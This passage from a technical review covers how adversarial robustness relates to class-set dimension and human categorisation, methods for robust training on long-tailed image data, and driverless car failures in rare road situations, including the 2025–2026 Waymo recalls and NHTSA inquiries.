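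For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, and a second method, which uses distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP's ratio was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

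Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change can reach it. They derived this for an artificial set shaped like a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a D-dimensional space. The part of the squared distance outside the set's own directions averages (D − d)/6, so increasing d brings a random point closer to the set. In their simulation in 3,072 dimensions, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for the flattest sets to about 50 for the fullest.

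They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found, as predicted, that more robust networks had sets of lower dimension and that random noise lay farther from those sets. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. Samples started to look like a recognisable dog, deer or horse only in the lowest-dimensional classes of robust networks, where the ratios were 80 to 140 in one network and about 300 in a less robust one.

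These are correlations, and only the artificial example supports the step from dimension to vulnerability. The sampling method also makes the two hard to separate. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change makes it classify noise as a cat, the samples remain nearly as varied as the noise they started from, and the ratio is close to 3,072. High dimension may then be a result of fragility instead of its cause. The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also a problem because robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs only 60% to 70% confidence, so for them the set leaves out many ordinary cats.

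A better test of cause would train networks directly to have lower-dimensional sets, without adversarial examples, and check whether they become robust.

### Do robust networks sort images as people do?

Adversarially trained networks are sensitive to some of the same things as people. In a 2020 study on digits and CIFAR-10, when a robust and a standard network disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this agreement goes by comparing robust networks with each other.

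They took four robust ImageNet models and two classes at a time, such as lion and race car. A search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator to find pictures that one model confidently called a lion and another a race car. It did this by minimising

−log(first model's probability of "lion") − log(second model's probability of "race car"),

which is low only when both probabilities are high. The generator kept the pictures object-like, though some were still strange. For each of 1,008 pictures, ten of the study's 60 participants chose between the two labels.

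The four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around them, about the same as guessing (50%). The majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four models had to average 50%, because the two models behind each picture always disagree and exactly one of them matches any given person. But one model could still have done much better than the rest, and none did, even on pictures that all ten participants labelled the same way.

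Results from seventeen other robust models are stronger evidence because those models were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often.

The study included no standard networks, so its results don't show how much adversarial training had helped. The pictures were also designed to be unusual and lay far outside the 4/255 neighbourhoods of real photographs that the models had been trained to handle, so the disagreements don't contradict the models' measured robustness.

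Salvatore and colleagues found that classes look more natural as networks become more robust, whereas Reznik and colleagues found no link between robustness and agreement with people. The results may differ because the two studies covered different ranges of robustness. Salvatore's 18 CIFAR-10 networks ranged from entirely fragile to the best available, while Reznik's 17 ImageNet models all came from near the top of the leaderboard. Adversarial training may bring a network closer to human categories at first, but further gains on the benchmark may add little.

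## Rare classes in unbalanced data (2019–2026)

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but real-world datasets are seldom this balanced. A wildlife camera may record 100,000 images of deer and 100 of lynx, and a skin clinic sees far more harmless moles than melanomas. Models trained on such data usually do badly on the rare classes. Adversarial training can leave a rare class with almost no robustness even when the average score looks acceptable.

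### Few examples and a learned preference

Models classify rare classes poorly for two reasons. First, a hundred pictures of lynx show only a few of the poses and backgrounds in which lynx appear, so the model learns a poor description of them. Second, the model learns that "deer" is usually the right answer. Suppose a blurred shape is 50 times as likely in a picture of a lynx as in a picture of a deer, but deer pictures are 1,000 times as common. The odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of deer, so standard training teaches the model to answer "deer".

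That answer is correct if the developer wants the fewest errors on the pictures the camera takes, but it is a problem when missing a lynx matters more than mislabelling a deer.

Logit adjustment removes the preference. Aditya Menon and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and Jiawei Ren and colleagues published essentially the same loss that year as "balanced softmax". During training, the software adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data, π, to that class's score z:

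loss = −log( e^(z_y + log π_y) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ + log πᵢ) ).

If the training data contains 1,000 times as many pictures of deer as of lynx, the terms added to the two classes' scores differ by ln 1,000 = 6.9. This gives "deer" a 6.9-point advantage on every training picture, so the network classifies a lynx correctly only if its own score for "lynx" is more than 6.9 points above its score for "deer". The software omits the added terms when the network is used after training.

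A developer can also correct an ordinary network after training by subtracting log π from its scores. For the blurred shape, that network scores "deer" 3.0 points (ln 20) above "lynx", and the correction puts "lynx" 3.9 points ahead. But 20 of every 21 such pictures show deer, so the correction finds more lynx by mislabelling more deer.

Menon and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-LT, a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,280 pictures of the most common class and 5 of the rarest. The average error rate across classes fell from about 53% to 49%.

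In 2019, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tried a different remedy on the same images. They trained a network normally, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on batches drawn equally from every class.

| Classes in ImageNet-LT | Normal training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 training images | 65.9% | 61.8% |
| 20 to 100 | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| Under 20 | 7.7% | 27.4% |
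| All | 44.4% | 49.6% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on the rarest classes and fell by about 4 on the common ones. Only the last layer changed, so the rest of the network must already have been extracting useful information about rare classes. Accuracy on the rare classes was still less than half that on the common ones, because reweighting cannot supply poses and backgrounds that the training pictures lack.

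### Why a model may need to memorise

Neural networks often fit even the oddest pictures in their training set, and Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that accurate learning from long-tailed data requires this. Suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs contains one picture of each of 1,000 unusual kinds, such as a lynx seen from above, and each kind makes up about 1 in 10,000 future pictures. Together, these kinds account for about 10% of future pictures. A learner that ignores single examples as probable noise will tend to get them wrong.

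Some of the single examples are noise, such as mislabelled pictures, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish them from the others. Fitting the noisy examples does little harm, because few future pictures resemble them. Feldman concluded that limits on memorisation, including some methods for protecting the privacy of training data, reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of input.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for the effect in real networks in 2020. They wanted to know how much one training image i helps with one test image j:

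influence of i on j = P(j correct, trained with i) − P(j correct, trained without i).

Retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken too long, so the researchers trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. Each image was therefore missing from about 30% of the runs. By comparing the runs with and without a given training image, they could estimate its influence on every test image at once.

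"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) counted pairs of training and test images in which training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. The training image also had to be memorised, meaning that networks were much less likely to label it correctly when it was left out of training. There were 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Many paired images were near-duplicates or showed the same unusual view. Removing memorised images also lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

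A network can memorise a rare example and still misclassify others like it. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks that correctly classified nearly all the training pictures of waterbirds on land but misclassified many new ones. Feldman's argument applies to test pictures that closely resemble the memorised one.

### Rare groups without a label

A common class can contain a rare group that the model handles badly. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification and described a medical example in 2019. They tested a network trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and about 80% of the positive X-rays in the test set showed a drain.

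AUC is the chance that the network scores a random positive X-ray higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had partly learned to detect the drain, which is the treatment, and it performed worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

Logit adjustment cannot correct the gap between X-rays with and without a drain, because both groups have the same label and the method adjusts only for label frequency. A radiologist had to mark which X-rays showed a drain before anyone could measure the gap.

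### Concepts that are rare on the web

Models like CLIP have no fixed list of classes, but the web images they learn from are still unbalanced. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including CLIP-type classifiers and image generators. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

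Steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more examples. If accuracy on a concept rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in pictures of it, going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds 10 points, but the next 10 points take another 9,000 pictures. This relationship persisted when the researchers controlled for similarity between training and test images. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, the models did much worse than on ImageNet. Collecting more images from the web mostly adds pictures of concepts that are already common.

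### Adversarial training's uneven cost

Adversarial training produces unequal accuracy across classes even when each class has the same number of images. In 2021 Han Xu and colleagues reported that a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93% of unaltered automobile images and 67% of attacked ones, compared with 65% and 17% for cats. Standard training produced no comparable disparity on unaltered images.

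Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, also found that birds, cats and deer were much less robust than other classes in balanced CIFAR-10. The network's features for cats were spread out and partly overlapped with those of other classes, so a small change to a cat image was more likely to change its predicted class.

Wu and colleagues then trained on CIFAR-10-LT, an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Its imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. A ratio of 50 means 5,000 images of aeroplanes, 100 of trucks, and steadily falling numbers in between. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy most for the rare classes. The common classes became more robust than in a network trained on balanced data, because the network favoured them and its answers were harder to change with an attack.

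Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, explain this with an artificial problem. A common class has r times as many examples as a rare one. Each input has n features, drawn from bell curves with standard deviation 1 and mean η for the common class or −η for the rare one. The best classifier adds up the features, divides by √n, and adds a constant that favours the common class:

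- standard training: ln r / (2√n·η);
- adversarial training with budget ε: ln r / (2√n·(η − ε)).

An attack reduces the evidence in each feature from η to η − ε, so the classifier relies more on which class is common. With n = 100, η = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and r = 50, the constants are 0.98 and 1.96, and the error rates under attack are as follows.

| Training | Common class | Rare class | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
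| Standard | 2.4% | 49% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.2% | 83% | 1.8% |

Adversarial training nearly halves the overall error but makes the rare class much less robust. Setting the constant to zero, as logit adjustment would, gives both classes an error rate of 16%.

Cho and colleagues observed the same reversal on CIFAR-10-LT. With a small perturbation budget of 2/255, a standard network was more robust on the rarest class than an adversarially trained one. This cannot happen at the usual budget of 8/255, because a standard network's accuracy under PGD is zero at that budget.

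### RoBal and the balanced loss

Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with about 15 existing remedies for unbalanced data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, measured on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

| Remedy | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Logit adjustment during training | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% |
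| Logit adjustment after training | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% |
| Last layer retrained for one pass | 70.88% | 29.81% | 28.59% |
| Last layer rescaled by class size | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |

Clean accuracy was easy to improve, but robust accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the last layer seemed to raise robustness by almost 10 points under PGD, but nearly all of the gain disappeared under AutoAttack. Changing the size of the scores had only weakened the gradient that PGD uses to find attacks.

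Their own method, RoBal, scores each class using the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector, ignoring their lengths. In an ordinary network, rare classes tend to have shorter weight vectors, which puts them at a disadvantage. RoBal also adds logit adjustment, extra margins between classes and a TRADES term. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.04%, with 74.51% accuracy on clean images.

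Most of RoBal's parts turned out to be unnecessary. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) added them one at a time to plain adversarial training. With only logit adjustment, which they call the balanced loss, a smaller network scored 29.48% under AutoAttack, compared with 29.54% for full RoBal. Each pass took 21 seconds instead of 39 and used a little over half the memory.

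They also found that RoBal's published code did not match its paper. The code shrank the weight updates so much after the 60th pass that the network practically stopped learning, which hid the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues had described. With the paper's schedule, robust accuracy fell as training continued.

Yue and colleagues countered the overfitting with data augmentation, which randomly rotates, shears, recolours or otherwise alters the training pictures. Earlier studies had found that augmentation alone did not improve robustness on balanced data, but it did on this unbalanced data. A single type of alteration rarely helped, and three did harm when used alone, but adding those three to a mix of eleven others raised robust accuracy from 32.12% to 34.24%. Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the pictures, which makes sense for classes with only a hundred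 originals.

On a larger network, RoBal scored 30.49% under AutoAttack, the balanced loss 32.80%, and the balanced loss with augmentation 37.15%. Augmentation accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.66-point improvement over RoBal. Almost every class became more robust, especially the five rarest. Cats remained the least robust class even though six other classes had fewer training images, so counting images does not identify every weak class.

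### Copying a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues tackled the rarest classes by training two networks in turn:

1. Build a balanced training set by repeating rare images and discarding some common ones. At a ratio of 50, this gives 2,500 images per class.
2. Train a "teacher" network on it against PGD for 30 passes.
3. Train a new network on the full unbalanced set with the balanced loss, plus a term that draws its output on each attacked image towards the teacher's output on the unaltered image.

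On CIFAR-100-LT, the teacher was less robust overall than networks trained on all the data, but more robust on the ten rarest classes. The second network learned from both sources and was more robust than all of them, both overall and on the ten rarest classes.

The next table shows the CIFAR-10-LT results at a ratio of 50 for each network at its best point in training. The figures for the nine other classes follow from the overall score, since every class has the same number of test images. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights and does not correct for imbalance.

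| Method | All classes, AutoAttack | All classes, PGD | Nine other classes, PGD | Rarest class, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 27.57% | 29.30% | 32.4% | 1.0% |
| AWP | 30.35% | 32.42% | 36.0% | 0.2% |
| RoBal | 28.83% | 35.33% | 35.6% | 33.1% |
| Balanced loss | 32.27% | 35.87% | 37.4% | 22.0% |
| Self-distillation | 34.32% | 38.85% | 39.1% | 36.9% |

AWP ranks above RoBal in overall accuracy under AutoAttack, although AWP misclassified 998 of 1,000 attacked trucks. RoBal's PGD scores are probably somewhat inflated, since AutoAttack lowers its overall accuracy so much, but hardly enough to reverse the comparison on trucks.

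The paper's abstract gives a 20.3-point gain for the rarest class. That figure compares networks at the end of training, when RoBal had overfitted and its score on trucks had fallen to 15.9%. At each network's best point in training, the gain was 3.8 points, and 10.9 points on a bigger network.

Self-distillation cannot make up for a severe shortage of training images. In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, the ten rarest classes have only 10 to 14 training images each. On these classes, self-distillation reached 5.2% robust accuracy, compared with 4.2% for the balanced loss.

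### Weighting classes by their errors

Also in March 2025, Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *TAET*, proposed finding weak classes by their losses instead of their sizes, which can help cats as well as trucks. The network trains on unaltered images for 40 passes, which saves time, and then on attacked ones for 60. In the second stage, the training loss combines the average of the class losses with two terms that grow when some classes lag behind. Class losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 average 1.0, as do three losses of 1.0, but the added terms are 0.5 and 0.5 for the uneven set and 0 and 0.33 for the even one.

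At a ratio of 10, accuracy under PGD on the five rarest classes was:

| Method | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 14.7% | 17.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 10% |
| Balanced loss | 23.0% | 27.0% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 19% |
| Two-stage training | 23.7% | 34.8% | 32.5% | 36.3% | 27% |

Wang and colleagues also scored the networks on balanced robustness, the average of the classes' robust accuracies, as well as ordinary robust accuracy, which averages over images. The two scores would be equal if every class had the same number of test images. Theirs differ widely, so their test set must be unbalanced too.

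On unbalanced data, ordinary average accuracy can move in the wrong direction. As the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, the balanced loss's ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.99% to 45.78%, while its balanced robustness fell from 25.26% to 18.29%. At a ratio of 100, about 40% of the images come from the most common class and about 0.4% from the rarest, so a network can raise its ordinary accuracy by sacrificing all accuracy on the rare classes.

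The size of the improvement is less certain than the case for the new measure. At a ratio of 10, Wang and colleagues measured 25.26% accuracy under AutoAttack for the balanced loss, about 14 points below the 39.12% that Yue and colleagues had found with a network of the same design. Wang and colleagues tested networks at the end of training, after overfitting had set in, but in Yue's experiments at a ratio of 50, testing at that stage lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. On DermaMNIST, a real collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven categories, two-stage training beat the balanced loss by only 0.7 points, 21.74% to 21.04%. Random guessing would score about 14%.

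### Results from 2026

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, change the attack used in training. They give rare classes a larger perturbation budget and common ones a smaller one, which pushes the boundary away from the rare classes. For a class c that is K_c times smaller than the largest, the budget is

ε_c = (1 − α + α·√(log K_c) / average of √(log K) over all training images) · ε.

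With α = 0.1 and a standard budget of 8 brightness steps, the most common class in CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50 would get 7.2 steps and the rarest would get 9.6. RobustLT raises the budgets gradually over the early part of training.

Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, keep these budgets and also track which wrong answers the attacks produce. Attacked images from rare classes often end up in particular common classes. During training, the software regularly attacks a sample of images and looks for pairs of classes where such errors are frequent, the wrong class is common and the two have similar features. It then adds a penalty that separates only those pairs. Their comparison on CIFAR-10-LT covers several of the earlier methods:

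| Method | Robust accuracy, all classes | Robust accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 26.28% | 13.19% |
| RobustLT, added to plain training | 30.88% | 18.60% |
| Balanced loss | 31.98% | 22.75% |
| Two-stage training | 33.32% | 26.12% |
| RoBal | 33.47% | 26.71% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 35.31% | 27.93% |

The new method more than doubles the rare classes' robust accuracy compared with plain training, but beats the five-year-old RoBal by only 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100-LT, the difference for rare classes is 0.09 points. Part of its advantage over RobustLT must come from logit adjustment, which plain training with RobustLT lacks. The comparison leaves out self-distillation and the balanced loss with augmentation, the strongest methods in the earlier studies. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian,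 Yang and Yu, 2026) reports gains for rare classes from spacing the classes evenly inside the network and penalising adversarial examples whose features are untypical of their class.

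## Driverless fleets and rare road situations (2020–2026)

Rare situations also cause trouble for driverless cars. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2026 it was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. A situation that one person might meet once in a lifetime of driving turns up somewhere in a fleet that busy every week. Developers struggle to predict how their cars will handle such situations, because even a large test contains few examples.

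### Too few cases to measure

Suppose a situation appears in one of every 10,000 images. A test set of 50,000 images then holds about five examples. A classifier with an error rate of e on such images gets all five right with probability (1 − e)⁵. Setting this to 0.05 gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

If a model handles a rare situation correctly in five out of five examples, this rules out only error rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. With n successes and no failures, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 examples. If the situation appears in one in 10,000 images, finding that many examples means collecting about 3 million images.

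Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, the fleet must drive n miles without a death, where

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

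The test requires about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles.

The calculation treats every mile as a trial of the same system, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, describes a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus started moving again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by that summer, but those miles could not have revealed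 the fault because it was introduced later.

Miles driven on older software are still some evidence about a new version if the update changes little. But it is hard to know which behaviour an update has left unchanged, since nobody at Waymo had meant to change how the cars treated school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives a pace of about two million miles a week. At that rate, driving 275 million miles on a single version would take more than two and a half years.

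### Simulating the dangerous moments

A simulator can cover millions of miles overnight, but if its traffic is realistic, dangerous moments are as rare there as on the road. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this the "curse of rarity". It affects training as well as testing, because nearly all recorded driving is uneventful and the few moments that carry information about crashes barely affect the average gradient. The problem gets worse as the cars improve, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from.

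One remedy is to make dangerous events common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of a simulated drive x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated crash rate over N drives is

(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all drives that end in a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 100,000, and the driverless car crashes in a tenth of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million drives to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator stages a cut-in on half of all drives, 2,000 drives give 1,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes, with 50,000 times fewer drives. To correct for the extra cut-ins, each crash is weighted by the real cut-in rate divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated crash rate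 is then 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or one in a million.

Real traffic is harder to alter in this way because many vehicles act at every moment, the weights multiply over a long drive, and a few drives can dominate the average. Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023. They trained a network to control the surrounding vehicles, which drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only at critical moments. To train it, they cut the uneventful moments out of the simulated drives and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on two test tracks, with virtual traffic fed into its software. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

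The speed-up applies only to dangers that the simulator can produce. Its traffic came from records of how people drive, so it covers sudden braking and careless lane changes well. It contains no flooded underpass unless someone adds one, and that person must also estimate how often cars encounter it, because otherwise p(x) is a guess.

### Collections of rare scenes

Another approach is to search existing recordings for unusual scenes. *CODA*, a 2022 collection by Kaican Li and colleagues, contains 1,500 real road scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Software used laser measurements and camera images to propose objects that ordinary detectors might miss, and people then checked the proposals. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall (the share of objects found) of at most 12.8%. Because the scenes were selected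 for their difficulty, as in ImageNet-A, these scores do not estimate how often a detector fails on the road.

Waymo's own collection, WOD-E2E (2025), tests driving instead of detection. It contains 4,021 recorded segments (about 12 hours) of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as unusual construction sites and debris in the road. A model receives a rough route and images from eight cameras, and must plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Human raters scored several possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model earns a high score if its path is close to one they rated highly.

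*Poutine*, a vision-language model by Luke Rowe and colleagues, won Waymo's 2025 competition with an average score of 7.99. An earlier version scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, almost the same as the path the recorded car had taken. The test has two limits, so these scores don't show that the problem is nearly solved. The recording does not react to the model, so a small mistake never grows into a larger one. The 4,021 scenes also divide into so many kinds that some kinds probably have only a few examples, the same problem as with the five images.

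### The first failures on the road

In an unusual crash in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over as its rules required, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and General Motors gave up the driverless taxi business the following year.

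In Phoenix that December, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes, because the software had wrongly predicted where the truck would go. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, which would have been unlikely with two human drivers.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

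Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, assists a human driver, who must supervise it at all times. Since 2021 Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Glare, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view, so the company added software that is supposed to detect when the view is too poor and warn the driver.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into this warning software to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it may seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. The preliminary stage covered an estimated 2.41 million cars. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software had not detected the poor visibility or had warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

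The system did not perceive the road properly or detect that its view was impaired. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had kept the company from identifying such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. Glare and fog are rare as a share of all images, but every driver meets them, and the artificial fog in ImageNet-C had drawn attention to the weakness years earlier.

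### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and laser sensors. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five recalls over rare situations. A driverless car recall is usually a software update or a new restriction, and does not require a trip to a garage.

| Filed | Situation | Cars | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, already installed |
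| April 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Restrictions; final fix in development |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final fix in development |
| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | Software, already installed |

News reports sometimes confuse these counts, especially 3,791 and 3,871, which belong to different recalls. The first three counts come from Waymo's filings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each of the last two. The counts rose mostly because the fleet grew, though the recalls also covered somewhat different generations of the driving system. NHTSA's first school-bus inquiry estimated 2,000 cars, and the recall replaced that estimate with an exact count two months later.

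### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The failure was in the decision to continue, so better water detection would not have helped.

Another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water earlier, on 4 April, Traffic Technology Today reported. On the day of the second incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places where a fast road might flood. It filed the recall on 30 April without a final remedy.

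In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions had evidently not been enough. Such restrictions rely on forecasts of where water will collect, so the car's software must still handle any water the forecast missed.

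### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the August 2025 update, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and drove the car on to make room. Here too the software had recognised the bus but made the wrong decision. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, but no collisions.

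Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the company's claim that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

A later incident resulted instead from an error by a human assistant whose job was to catch the software's mistakes. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the car sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, a question about whether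 this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA states that most of the incidents reported during its first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The reports could have several causes, as the January incident suggests, so their timing does not prove that the original fault survived. The agency has asked for the causes, and the query was still open at the start of December.

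### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the cars did not recognise the signs, a failure of perception. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. In these cases, the report says that the software may have missed the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards (a failure of decision-making), or both.

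The company took its cars off the freeways, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down when uncertain, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Another three followed on 9 November, when three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

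On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), and filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November.

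The company has not published the cause of the autumn incidents. On Interstate 280, the car's attempt to overtake the police vehicles suggests that it detected them correctly but made a wrong decision because it did not identify why they were driving slowly.

### An officer out of sight

The fifth recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a shorter, consistent account and reports that the company finished installing a correction on 6 November.

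The car had detected the signal and interpreted it correctly, so the fault lay in how long it treated the instruction as valid. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four ordinary cars they tested kept a road sign in memory until they had passed it. Both a sign and an officer's order to stop remain valid when a lorry blocks the car's view. But the order eventually ends, and a car that keeps following it for too long will block the junction.

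### Waymo's published crash rates

Despite these failures, Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The most detailed peer-reviewed study, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

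Kusano and colleagues counted every crash involving a Waymo, regardless of who was at fault. They based the human benchmark on police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They limited it to the kinds of streets Waymo drove on, gave more weight to the districts where its cars spent the most time, and adjusted for minor injuries that nobody reports to the police.

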